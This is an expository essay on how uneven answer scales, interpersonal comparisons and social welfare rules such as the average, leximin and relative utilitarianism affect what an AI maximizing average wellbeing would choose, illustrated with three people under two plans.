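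Kaiser and Vendrik are less confident about scales with three answers. By matching an American survey that offered "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" with another that used a ten-point scale, they estimated that the three answers correspond to about 4.14, 7.30 and 9.28 out of 10. This makes the lower step 1.6 times as large as the upper one. With those values, group A, with everybody in the middle, has a higher average than group B (7.30 to 7.22), so plausible values are enough to produce the reversal in the table above. In the case of the Easterlin paradox, the fall in average happiness disappears only when the ratio between the steps reaches 2.11. Kaiser and Vendrik accept that ratio as possible, but no relabelling of the three answers produces a statistically significant rise.

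A researcher can avoid the labelling problem by comparing medians, since the person in the middle stays in the middle however anyone stretches the scale. But the median is a poor substitute for W, because under Plan X it is 8 and would still be 8 if Chidi's score fell from 2 to 0.

### How people space the answers

Kaiser and Lepinteur define an index C to measure how uneven the steps are. C is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by the largest possible standard deviation. It ranges from 0, when all the steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole range.

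In April 2026, researchers asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each person then saw a line with a slider for each possible answer and moved the sliders until the distances between them matched what the answers had meant to that person. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout wouldn't suggest equal spacing. Participants had to spend at least a minute on the task, and the main analysis includes only the 883 who passed an attention check and showed that they understood the exercise.

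The average C was 0.17. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, about another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5. Other methods gave similar results, which is some reassurance, since people may not have such exact spacings in mind before they see the sliders. In one test, researchers told a random half of a sample to treat the scale as linear, and comparing their answers with everyone else's implied a C of 0.12. In another, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in feet and inches, so the true distances were known. This implied a C of about 0.14.

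So people space the answers fairly evenly, and the more extreme scales in Bond and Lang's argument look unlikely. But this doesn't settle the choice between Plan X and Plan Y. The two plans tie if each step between 2 and 5 is worth 1.10 points, each step between 6 and 8 is worth 0.83, and each of the others is worth 1.01. That spacing has a C of about 0.03, less than a fifth of the average in the experiment. The larger steps do have to be lower on the scale, and the evidence is unclear on whether they are. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's earlier experiments, the methods gave roughly similar estimates of how uneven the steps were but different estimates of which steps were the large ones.

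### Signs and trade-offs

To see how much this matters for existing research, Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran the analyses in 73 wellbeing papers published in leading economics journals since 2010. This gave them 28,522 estimates of how factors such as marriage or inflation relate to wellbeing. For each estimate, they calculated the smallest C that would reverse its sign, turning an apparent benefit into a harm or vice versa.

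About 60% of the signs can be reversed if any order-preserving scale is allowed, and about 25% if C has to stay within the range they consider plausible, up to about 0.2. Even the lower figure overstates the risk to economists' claimed findings, because 81% of the estimates concern background variables that the original papers didn't print. A plausible scale could reverse hardly any of the estimates that the papers' conclusions rest on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Happiness research isn't unusually fragile, either. In the top five journals, some order-preserving scale could reverse the sign of 41% of estimates about wellbeing, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

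The sizes of effects depend much more on the choice of scale than their signs do. For nine studies that included both unemployment and household income, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how large a change in the logarithm of income would match the effect of being unemployed. The average ranged from 2 to 5 across plausible scales and from 1 to 10 across all order-preserving scales.

Because these are logarithms, the differences in money are far larger. With a ratio of 2, someone who loses their job would need about 7 times their former household income to be as satisfied as before, and with a ratio of 5, about 150 times. The second figure is hard to believe, which suggests that these regressions would give poor exchange rates even if we knew the steps. A single large American survey gives a narrower range. For a household on $54,000 a year, the compensation for unemployment is about $226,000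 a year if the steps are equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 across plausible scales.

An economist who wants to know whether unemployment makes people unhappy needs only the sign of the effect. An AI that maximizes W also needs the size, because nearly everything it could do with a limited budget is good for somebody, and it has to decide which good is larger. Suppose it can either keep one person in work or raise the household incomes of 30 people by 10%. Each raise adds about 0.095 to the logarithm of income, so together they add 2.86. If unemployment lowers satisfaction as much as losing 2 units of log income, the AI should choose the raises. If it lowers satisfaction as much as losing 5, the AI should save the job. Both values are within the plausible range, and both are consistent with jobs and money being good for people.

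### What the answers predict

Even so, people do not pick their numbers at random. In the studies that Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran, reported wellbeing fell after people suffered violence or dropped into poverty. They also describe a 2022 study in which Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people's satisfaction with their jobs, relationships, housing and health predicted who would later change jobs, divorce, move home or go to hospital. They say each step on the scale made about the same difference to the probability. The pattern appeared in British, German and Australian data.

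This is strong evidence that the answers carry information about something people care about enough to act on. It is also some evidence that the steps on the scale are equal, but only if the probability of leaving a job rises in a straight line with true dissatisfaction. People may put up with a moderately bad job for years and leave only when it becomes unbearable. In that case, a straight line between their ratings and their resignations would mean the steps are uneven.

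An experiment by the economist Bernard van Praag, which Kaiser and Vendrik discuss, gives independent support for roughly equal steps. He asked people to give numbers from 1 to 1,000 to five verbal labels, without telling them what the labels described. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.09 for "very bad", 0.20 for "bad", 0.47 for "not bad, not good", 0.67 for "good" and 0.87 for "very good". Kaiser and Vendrik call this roughly linear, which is true of the upper half, but the step from "bad" to the middle was more than twice the step from "very bad" to "bad". The scale is close enough to linear for a researcher who wants to know whether an effect is positive or negative, but the uneven steps could change whether an AI decides to help the worst off or the merely dissatisfied.

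### Machine estimates

A designer might hope to avoid questionnaires by having a model estimate happiness directly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took an early step in 2020 with ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. In the part on utilitarianism, people ranked short written scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. The researchers then trained language models to give each scenario a number, with higher numbers for more pleasant scenarios. In 2022 Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues extended the work to video clips, training models to predict how viewers would feel.

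The output looks like a cardinal score, but a model trained this way has seen only rankings. The usual method treats the probability that people will rank scenario 1 above scenario 2 as

1 / (1 + e^−(U1 − U2))

where U1 and U2 are the model's scores. The AI Safety Book's wellbeing model scored diverting a train from three people to one 3.3 points above doing nothing. If its scores came from this kind of training, that gap means that the model puts the chance of people preferring the first outcome at about 96%. It doesn't mean that the first outcome is better by 3.3 units of wellbeing.

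When someone adds up the scores, it matters whether they reflect how strongly people prefer a scenario or only how many people prefer it. Almost everybody would rather find 20 dollars than 10, so a model can give those two scenarios very different scores, although the extra 10 dollars hardly affects anyone's life. If people split evenly between taking a better job in a distant city and staying near their family, the model would give those two scenarios about the same score, even if the choice makes a great difference to each person.

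Current language models can also answer the 0 to 10 question for someone, based on a description of their life. This could make surveys cheaper and fill in missing answers, but it can't show how large the steps on the scale are. A model that predicted human answers perfectly would give 8, 8 and 2 for Ana, Ben and Chidi under Plan X, and we still wouldn't know whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Training a model on people's choices between gambles would provide relative sizes, but for differences in preference rather than happiness.

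## Comparing one person's happiness with another's

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi each space their answers evenly. Each person's scores are then cardinal, but adding different people's scores together may still make no sense. An inch ruler and a centimetre ruler both have evenly spaced marks, but adding a reading from one to a reading from the other gives a meaningless total. Similarly, one point on Chidi's scale could represent more happiness than one point on Ana's, or his scale could start from a different level of happiness.

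### Units and levels

The table keeps Ana's and Ben's scores as they are and translates Chidi's onto their scale in three ways.

| Chidi's answers | Plan X | Plan Y | Higher average | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 8, 8, 2 (average 6) | 6, 6, 5 (average 5.67) | X | Y |
| Doubled | 8, 8, 4 (average 6.67) | 6, 6, 10 (average 7.33) | Y | Y |
| Raised by 5 | 8, 8, 7 (average 7.67) | 6, 6, 10 (average 7.33) | X | X |

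If each of Chidi's points is worth two of the others', Plan X counts as a loss of 6 for him, which is more than the 4 points Ana and Ben gain between them, so Plan Y has the higher average. The plans tie when one of his points is worth one and a third of theirs, and Plan Y has the higher average at any higher ratio.

If Chidi is just a harsh grader who feels 5 points better than he says, the AI still picks Plan X, because the extra points are added under both plans and cancel out in the comparison. Under a rule that favours the worst-off person, though, the choice changes from Plan Y to Plan X, because the lowest score under Plan X is now Chidi's 7, while the lowest under Plan Y is Ana's and Ben's 6.

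Unit comparability lets us compare people's gains and losses, though perhaps not their absolute levels. This is enough to apply the average objective as long as the same people exist under both plans. Level comparability lets us say who is better off, though perhaps not by how much, which is enough to apply a rule based only on how well off the worst-off person is. A nurse who can tell which of two patients is in more pain, but not which of them a drug would help more, has level comparability without unit comparability.

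No single number is the correct one for a person's welfare. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, compares welfare scores to masses, which we can write in kilograms or grams without changing what anything weighs. Doubling everyone's scores likewise changes only the units. If there are no facts about how Chidi's welfare compares with other people's, doubling only his scores also changes only the units, and both sets of numbers describe the three lives equally well. But the AI chooses Plan X with one set and Plan Y with the other, so its decision would depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

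In 1970 Amartya Sen gave economists a framework that can accommodate either kind of comparison. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that an observer must first choose scales that she takes to be comparable, and that other people may disagree with her choice. She can use the framework to work out what follows from her scales, but not to settle a disagreement about them.

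### Robbins's objection

Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in the 1930s that no scientific method could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Ana can observe her own satisfaction by introspection and infer Ben's preferences from his choices, but she can't learn from either whether he is more satisfied than she is. In 1938 Robbins retold the story of an Indian official who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this view, but he didn't think anyone could refute it scientifically. He thought that economists who counted people equally were making a moral assumption. He didn't object to this, and Pivato (2010) notes in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that he accepted that such judgments had an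 important role in economics.

One reply is that people make these comparisons all the time, often with good reason. Pivato imagines Zara, who is healthy and safe along with her family and friends, and Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Hardly anyone would hesitate to say that Zara is better off. Rough comparisons like this are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move money from the extremely rich to the extremely poor, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague.

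Robbins could answer that being confident about a comparison is not the same as measuring it. But scientists often infer things they cannot observe, and human beings have similar nervous systems, cry out at similar injuries and recover in similar ways. The simplest explanation is that a broken leg hurts Ben about as much as it would hurt Ana. This is a good answer to the Brahmin, because similar nervous systems make a tenfold difference in people's capacity for happiness unlikely. They don't make a difference of a third unlikely, so the argument helps less with Plan X and Plan Y.

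Pivato also argues that people already compare different minds when they think about their own lives. Someone who says she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing herself with a person who had other tastes and beliefs. Someone deciding whether to start therapy has to compare the welfare of the person she is with that of the person she might become. If these comparisons make sense, it seems odd to say that comparisons between Ana and Ben don't. The cases do differ, because a woman can remember being a teenager and Ana can't remember being Ben. But the woman's memory may mislead her, and evidence discussed below suggests that people's memories of how satisfied they were often disagree with what they said at the time.

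### Changing places

These replies work best if h measures pleasure and pain, because then there is plausibly a fact about whose pain is worse, even if it is hard to discover. If h measures fulfilled desires, it is less clear what the corresponding fact would be. Ana's wish for a career and Chidi's wish for a large family may not have any feeling in common, and each person's choices between gambles determine only that person's own scale.

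The economist John Harsanyi proposed an answer in the 1950s. An observer imagines living as Ana and living as Chidi, with each person's tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances, and asks which she would prefer. She can then put different people on one cardinal scale by considering gambles between lives. If she is indifferent between living as Chidi under Plan Y and a fifty-fifty chance of living as Ana or as Chidi under Plan X, then Chidi's 5 under Plan Y lies halfway between Ana's 8 and his own 2 under Plan X.

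For everyone to share the scale, different observers have to agree on it. Harsanyi thought well-informed observers would, because differences in what people want have causes, such as biology and upbringing. He argued that if the description of each life includes all those causes, nothing remains that could make two observers prefer different lives.

The philosopher John Broome found a mistake in this argument in 1993. Putting the causes of Chidi's preferences into the description of his life doesn't remove the causes of the observer's own preferences. A monk and a banker can each imagine the other's life in full detail, including what it is like to want what the other wants, and each may still prefer his own, which would leave two scales and no neutral way to choose between them.

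In 2018, Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman thought that preferences about being other people make better sense than many critics allow. But they argued that a theory of welfare built on such preferences must conflict with the ordinary desire account, yield too few comparisons, or have other strange consequences. A designer could still use one observer's scale, or an average of many observers' scales, but would then have to choose the observers.

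### Rough comparisons

Sen looked for a position between full comparability and none. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If it obviously could not, we can make some comparisons, even if not precise ones. Sen therefore allows a range of possible weights on different people's happiness, and ranks one outcome above another only if its weighted total is higher for every set of weights in the range.

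Suppose one of Chidi's points is worth k of Ana's or Ben's. Plan X's lead in the total is

4 − 3k

If we know only that k is between 0.5 and 2, Plan X's lead could be anything from 2.5 to −2, so neither plan ranks above the other. If better evidence narrows the range to between 0.8 and 1.25, Plan X leads at every rate in it, by at least a quarter of a point. A plan more like Nero's might raise Ana from 6 to 7, leave Ben at 6 and drop Chidi from 5 to 2. Its lead over Plan Y is 1 − 3k, which is negative whenever k is above a third, so Plan Y ranks higher even across the wider range.

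This seems a reasonable description of what people know about one another. But it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, which is a drawback for an AI, and W was attractive because it ranked them all. A designer who uses Sen's method has to decide what the AI should do in the unranked cases, such as ask somebody or leave things as they are. These are also likely to be the cases people argue about, because those who gain and those who lose both have a lot at stake.

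### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

A simpler way around the problem is to rescale the scores. For each person, the designer sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 and places every other outcome in proportion:

u = (h − worst) / (best − worst)

Doubling all of Chidi's scores, or adding 5 to each, leaves u unchanged, so the size of his points and where his scale starts no longer matter. Economists call the rule that adds up these rescaled scores relative utilitarianism.

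Hibbard's limits of 0 and 1 are a looser version, since his simulated people don't have to use the whole range. He concedes that there is "no rigorous basis" for adding people's values, but defends the limits by comparing them to the principle of one person, one vote. Nobody can contribute more than 1 to the sum, and giving everyone the same maximum and minimum seems to him a fair way to resolve disagreements. He also expects averaging over many people to smooth out inconsistencies in how individuals assign values.

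A more formal argument for full rescaling comes from Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who proved in 1999 that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies certain conditions on how society should rank gambles. One condition is that swapping two people's preferences must not change the ranking. Another is that if everyone but Chidi is indifferent between two gambles, society must not go against his preference. A third is that removing redundant options must not change how society ranks the rest. An option is redundant if everyone regards it as equivalent to the same gamble among the remaining options.

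The conditions are attractive, but the rule uses only each person's preferences among gambles, which don't show whose gain is larger. The theorem is therefore an argument about how to share influence fairly when we have no other information about people, and often we do have some. It gives no reason to think that the distance between worst and best is the same for everyone.

Suppose an AI must choose between two actions. The first gives Ana chocolate ice cream, which she slightly prefers to vanilla, but causes Ben to lose a leg. The second gives Ana vanilla and saves Ben's leg. On a common scale, the first action might raise Ana's happiness from 7.0 to 7.1 and lower Ben's from 8 to 3. If each person's scores are rescaled so that the action they prefer gets a 1 and the other gets a 0, the totals are equal and the AI is indifferent. If Chidi also prefers chocolate and would get it along with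 Ana, the first action wins 2 to 1, so the AI chooses it and Ben loses his leg.

With only two options, the rule is majority voting. This seriously limits Hibbard's analogy, since equal votes give people equal influence whether they have a leg or a flavour at stake. Similarly, d'Aspremont and Gevers warn that comparisons derived from a voting procedure are unlikely to be adequate for judging how good an outcome is. Hibbard's looser version avoids the bad result if Ana values the two futures at 0.71 and 0.70. But it then relies on Ana and Ben meaning the same thing by 0 and 1, which the limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

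The rule can also reverse its ranking of two options when a third is added, even if nobody would choose the third. With only Plans X and Y available, the rescaled totals are 2 for X and 1 for Y. Now add Plan Z, which leaves Ana and Ben at 0 and Chidi at 2, and so is no better than Plan X for anyone. Ana's scores now run from 0 to 8, so the difference between 8 and 6, which was her whole range, is only a quarter of it. The same happens to Ben, while Chidi's scores still run from 2 to 5. Plan X still totals 2, but Plan Y rises to 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 and now ranks first. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the choice by adding bad ones.

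Dhillon and Mertens intended the rescaling to cover a broad, fixed set of outcomes, not just the ones available on a given day. This solves the problems with Plan Z and the ice cream, because Ana could lose a leg too, which makes the choice of flavour a tiny part of her range. But the rescaling now treats the gap between the worst and best possible lives as equally large for everyone. Suppose depression keeps Chidi between 0 and 5 whatever happens to him, while Ana and Ben can be anywhere from 0 to 10. Rescaling stretches his range to match theirs, which doubles each of his points. Plan Y then wins, as it did when we doubled Chidi's answers, even though in this case one of his points really is worth one of theirs.

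### Measuring how people use the scale

Researchers have tried to measure the differences in how people use rating scales, mostly by having everyone rate the same thing. The traditional method uses vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. If Ana and Ben picture the same life when they read a vignette, but she rates it 5 and he rates it 7, then his ratings are 2 points higher than hers for the same life, and a researcher can correct for that.

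But people who read the same vignette may not picture the same life. The economist Angus Deaton objected in 2011 that people may be unable to imagine circumstances very different from their own. They may also fill gaps in the vignette with details from their own lives, so that a contented person imagines a more contented character.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to get around this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody. They recruited American adults through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks and kept the 3,358 who passed their quality checks. These people rated 33 aspects of their lives on a slider from 0 to 100, and answered 18 calibration questions on the same slider. Nine were vignettes about narrow matters such as being able to remember things. For the other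 nine, people judged by eye how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was or how large a region was on the map of an invented continent. The true answers to these visual questions don't depend on how happy someone is, so if one person consistently gives higher numbers than another, the likely cause is how they use the slider.

The answers fitted a simple model. If the average respondent would give some state the number w, a particular person gives it roughly

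r = 60 + a + b(w − 60)

Here a is a shift, which raises or lowers all of someone's numbers, and b is a stretch, which spreads them out or bunches them together around 60. The shifts had a standard deviation of 7.87 points out of 100. The stretches averaged 1, and 95% of them lay between 0.4 and 1.6. These differences are large enough that, if two people with no shift rate something the average person would rate 80, the one with a stretch of 0.4 answers 68 and the one with a stretch of 1.6 answers 92.

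For the three people in the example, the estimates suggest that unit comparability is the bigger worry. Suppose Ana and Ben use the scale as the average respondent does. Plan Y wins if Chidi's stretch is below 0.75, because each of his points then covers more than one and a third of theirs. On the estimated distribution, about one person in five has a stretch that low. A shift would change the result under a rule that favours the worst-off only if Chidi felt more than 4 points out of 10 better than he says, which is about five times the standard deviation of the shifts.

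Some evidence suggests that the corrections work. Like Kaiser and Lepinteur's participants, the respondents rated their own height and gave it in feet and inches. A difference of one standard deviation in actual height went with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in the raw ratings and 0.85 in the corrected ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, the figure rose from 0.40 to 0.91. People also used the scales fairly consistently over time. When they answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretches and about half of the variation in shifts persisted.

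Correcting for differences in scale use barely changed the links between life satisfaction and things like income, marriage and unemployment, but it did change several of the corresponding results for anxiety. Benjamin and colleagues explain that life satisfaction averages about 70, a part of the scale that different groups use in much the same way, while freedom from anxiety averages about 55, a part they use differently. The corrections had the largest effect on inequality, reducing the estimated variance of wellbeing to less than half of what the raw answers implied. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error in people's answers, and only a fifth from adjusting for scale use.

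Age, income and the other characteristics in the survey explained only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% of the variation in stretches. Most of the differences are between individuals within each group, and many of them cancel out when a researcher compares large groups. They may not cancel out for an AI deciding between Chidi's loss and Ana's and Ben's gain, so it needs to know how these three people use the scale. Even 18 calibration questions gave such noisy estimates for individuals that the researchers recommend correcting only averages and other statistics for whole groups, not one person's score.

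Another, more basic limit is that the visual questions can show that Chidi avoids high numbers, but not that he feels everything more intensely than Ana does. If both of them use 100 for the greatest satisfaction they can imagine, and his is twice as strong as hers, they could still agree about every circle. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their corrected figures "common-scale" rather than "true" wellbeing. They also estimate that only about three fifths of the differences in scale use carry over from one kind of question to another. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, called the method a major innovation but wanted to see it tried on more diverse and reliable samples.

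The question matters in practice to the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing cost-effectively and compares charities by their effect on life satisfaction. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues review earlier work and conclude that people's answers are not perfectly comparable, but that the resulting biases are usually too small to turn an apparent benefit into a harm. They add that other researchers have questioned the methods behind this conclusion, and that nobody has properly checked whether different methods agree. Their pilot survey combined several methods, but its 128 participants were too few to settle anything about comparability.

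We have some reason to expect people to use scales alike, because a respondent who wants to be understood will try to use the numbers as she expects others to. Shared language probably helps. When YouGov asked people in 2018 to rate words from 0 to 10, "good" averaged 6.92 in Britain and 7.08 in the United States. These averages suggest close agreement about the word, but they don't show whether a good day feels the same to different people.

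### Scales that change over time

A person's scale may also change during their life. This matters for an AI that tracks W over many years, and it is relevant to the Easterlin paradox, the flat trend in reported happiness as Americans grew richer.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, started from a discrepancy in American surveys. In 1959, people rated their lives at an average of 6.58 on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. In 1964, the average was 6.81, but when interviewers asked people where they had stood five years earlier, the answers averaged only 5.92. People felt that their lives had improved far more than the average ratings had risen. The same gap appeared in survey after survey.

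One explanation is the hedonic treadmill. As people get richer they want more, so their satisfaction stays the same. Looking back, they judge their smaller income by today's standards and wrongly conclude that they were less satisfied then. The other explanation is rescaling. On this view, people did become more satisfied, but they also began to rate their satisfaction more strictly because their idea of the best possible life improved. They remember their old satisfaction fairly well and rate it on the new, stricter scale.

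Prati and Senik work out what follows if rescaling is the whole explanation. They assume that a person with satisfaction h reports

(h − k) / d

where k is how far the scale has shifted upward since 1959 and d is how far it has stretched. With a stretch of 1.1, someone whose satisfaction is 8 on the 1959 scale reports 7.3. The data can't identify k and d together, so Prati and Senik let one change at a time. Between 1959 and 1964, leaving aside errors of memory, a pure shift would be 6.58 − 5.92 = 0.66 points, which puts satisfaction in 1964 at 6.81 + 0.66 = 7.47. A pure stretch would be 6.58 / 5.92 = 1.11, which puts it at about 7.57.

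They link such steps together up to 2008, correcting for a small memory bias that they estimated by interviewing people twice, two weeks apart. Satisfaction roughly doubled over the half century if the scale only shifted, and rose to about two and a half times its 1959 level if the scale only stretched. National income per head almost tripled over the same period. The paradox disappears under either assumption, even if the steps of the scale are equal in size.

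These figures are hard to accept as they stand. On the stretching assumption, the average American in 2008 would have scored 17.2 on the 1959 scale, where 10 meant the best possible life. On the shifting assumption, which Prati and Senik consider less plausible, someone on the lowest rung in 2008 was about as satisfied as someone who answered between 5 and 6 in 1959. Each step also builds on the ones before it, so if people exaggerate how much their lives have improved by more than the memory correction allows for, the error grows with each step.

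Even so, some rescaling probably occurs. In one of their surveys, most respondents said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed. In short-term panel data, the corrected scores were more closely related to events in people's lives than the raw scores were. In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected average fell significantly. An AI that used only the raw average would have found no sign that Russia's invasion had made Ukrainians less satisfied.

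Prati and Senik accept that nobody has yet separated rescaling from the treadmill, and that both may be at work. An AI maximizing W would still have to take a position, because the two explanations imply different policies. If the treadmill explains the flat trend in the United States, half a century of growth did little for people's satisfaction, and an AI would have done better to pursue something else. If rescaling explains it, growth or something that came with it made people far more satisfied, but an AI guided by the reported scores would have seen no reason to pursue it.

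## Combining many people's happiness into one score

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, so that a point meant the same amount of happiness for Ana, Ben and Chidi, and their scales started from the same place. The designer would still need a rule for turning three scores into one. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function, and the average is one of many. For a fixed population, the sum can replace the average because both rank outcomes the same way. The available rules depend on what the AI knows about people, so it helps to start with very little information and add more.

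### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose an AI must spend a town's budget on a park, a clinic or a school, and knows only how three people rank them.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Clinic | School |
| Ben | Clinic | School | Park |
| Chidi | School | Park | Clinic |

Suppose an AI can build a park, a clinic or a school for three people. Ana and Chidi prefer the park to the clinic, Ana and Ben prefer the clinic to the school, and Ben and Chidi prefer the school to the park. Whatever the AI builds, two of the three would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Voting in rounds produces a winner but doesn't remove the cycle. If the park faces the clinic first and the winner then faces the school, the school wins. If the clinic faces the school first, the park wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can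 therefore decide the result.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. He asked which rules for combining rankings meet five conditions, given here in the form used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

1. The rule works however people happen to rank the options.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
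3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts that option higher.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference the social ranking follows regardless of what others want.
5. The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With two or more people and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

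*Three Brief Proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 1996) bases the argument on a voter who can move an option from the bottom of the social ranking to the top by changing only her own vote. Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps the fourth, and every voter ranks the school either first or last. The social ranking must then also put the school first or last. If it instead put the park above the school and the school above the clinic, every voter could move the clinic above the park without changing how they rank the school against either. The fifth condition would keep the park above the school and the school above the clinic, but the third would put the clinic above the park, creating a cycle.

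Now suppose everyone ranks the school last, and the voters move it to first place one at a time. The school starts at the bottom of the social ranking, finishes at the top and is never in the middle, so it must jump when one particular voter, Dana, moves it. Suppose Dana instead ranks the park first, the school second and the clinic third, while the voters who moved before her have the school first and those after her have it last. Everyone's preferences between the park and the school are the same as just before her move, when the school was at the bottom, so the park ranks above the school. Everyone's preferences between the school and the clinic are the same as just after her move, when the school was at the top, so the school ranks above the clinic. The park therefore ranks above the clinic, however everyone else ranks those two. By the same argument, for each of the other pairs, some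 voter decides the social ranking. That voter has to be Dana, because her vote alone changed where the school stood, so she is a dictator.

Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments, which people can reject. If selfish people are dividing a pie, a rule doesn't need to handle rankings in which someone wants a smaller slice. But an AI acting for a whole population can't rely on preferences being so orderly. One could also relax the second condition so that ties need not be consistent with one another. Allan Gibbard showed that this leaves only oligarchies, in which each member of some group can veto any social preference that goes against her own.

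Giving up the fifth condition works better. It allows the Borda count, in which each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that someone who knows nothing about how strongly people feel could sensibly use these points to estimate total happiness. In the town's case, all three projects get 3 points, so the estimate doesn't help choose between them.

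### Why cardinal scores are not enough

Rankings leave out how much people care, but in 1970 Amartya Sen proved that using cardinal scores instead doesn't solve the problem if the AI can't compare one person's scores with another's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) quotes his summary that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so Chidi's scores of 2 for Plan X and 5 for Plan Y could just as well be 0 and 1, or 10 and 1,000. Each pair shows that he prefers Plan Y, but not by how much. The size of a difference has meaning only when compared with another difference on his scale. That comparison requires a third option, which the fifth condition forbids the AI from using. The AI is therefore left with only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

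Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, avoids this result by giving up the fifth condition. That is why adding the bad Plan Z could reverse its ranking of Plans X and Y. Baccelli argues that rules like this still depend on comparing people. Treating the gap between Chidi's worst and best options as equal to the gap between Ana's compares the two people, even if nobody has measured anything.

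### What each kind of comparison permits

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules become possible once comparisons are allowed. They kept the condition about irrelevant alternatives and strengthened the one about unanimity, so that an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. They also required anonymity, which means that swapping people's scores makes no difference.

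With unit comparability, ranking outcomes by the sum of scores is the only rule left, as a case with two people shows. Suppose Ana and Ben, in that order, could score (8, 4) or (6, 6). Since only gains and losses are comparable, subtracting 2 from all of Ana's scores and adding 2 to all of Ben's doesn't change which outcome is better. The choice is then between (6, 6) and (4, 8). So if (8, 4) were better than (6, 6), then (6, 6) would be better than (4, 8), which would make (8, 4) better than (4, 8). But anonymity makes those two equally good, so (8, 4) can't be better than (6, 6). By the same reasoning it can't be worse, so (8, 4) and (6, 6) tie. In general, outcomes with equal totals tie, and the unanimity condition then ranks a higher total above a lower one.

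With level comparability alone, the sum is no longer usable, because an observer may stretch the common scale in any way that keeps all the levels in order. Replacing every score with its square root, for instance, takes Plan X from leading 18 to 17 to trailing 7.07 to 7.14. Such changes don't affect who is worst off. d'Aspremont and Gevers add that people whose welfare is the same either way should not influence the choice, and that the rule must not be the one that always puts the best-off first. The only rule left is leximin, which chooses the outcome where the worst-off person does better and, if there is a tie, moves on to the next worst-off.

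| What an observer can compare | Anonymous rules that remain | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own scores only | None | None |
| Gains and losses between people | The sum, or average | Plan X |
| Levels between people | Priority to the worst-off | Plan Y |
| Both | Either of these, and mixtures of the two | Depends on the rule |

A drawback of mixtures, such as the average plus the lowest score, is that Chidi's score can influence a choice that affects only Ana and Ben, because that score determines whether either of them is the worst-off.

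Roberts adds that ranking people's gains and losses by size is not enough to add them up. In moving from Plan Y to Plan X, Chidi loses more than either Ana or Ben gains, but their combined gains could still be larger or smaller than his loss. An observer needs to know how large the gains and losses are, and can work that out only by also considering other outcomes.

The other detail applies when both levels and differences are comparable, but the scale has no natural zero or unit. Suppose a rule treats scores of 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 8 and 14. It must then treat 9 and 12, and 6 and 18, as equally good too, because in each case one person loses half as much as the other gains. So the rule can't penalize large inequalities proportionally more than small ones.

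d'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that a rule could be chosen by asking which comparisons are easiest to make, because anyone willing to compare people's happiness at all would naturally compare both levels of happiness and differences in it. A designer who can make both comparisons could still either maximize the average or give priority to the worst-off, and choosing between them takes a moral judgment.

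### Four rules for the same six scores

Ana, Ben and Chidi score 8, 8 and 2 under Plan X, and 6, 6 and 5 under Plan Y.

| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 5.67 | Plan X |
| Lowest score | 2 | 5 | Plan Y |
| Product | 128 | 180 | Plan Y |
| Sum of square roots | 7.07 | 7.14 | Plan Y |

The average gives a point of happiness the same weight whoever gets it, but utilitarians who use it still have a reason to help the poor. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 adds nearly ten times as much happiness for someone on $10,000 a year as for someone on $100,000, so giving it to the poorer person raises the average more. Someone who dislikes Plan X may be thinking of the scores as money, when they already include the extra benefit to the poor.

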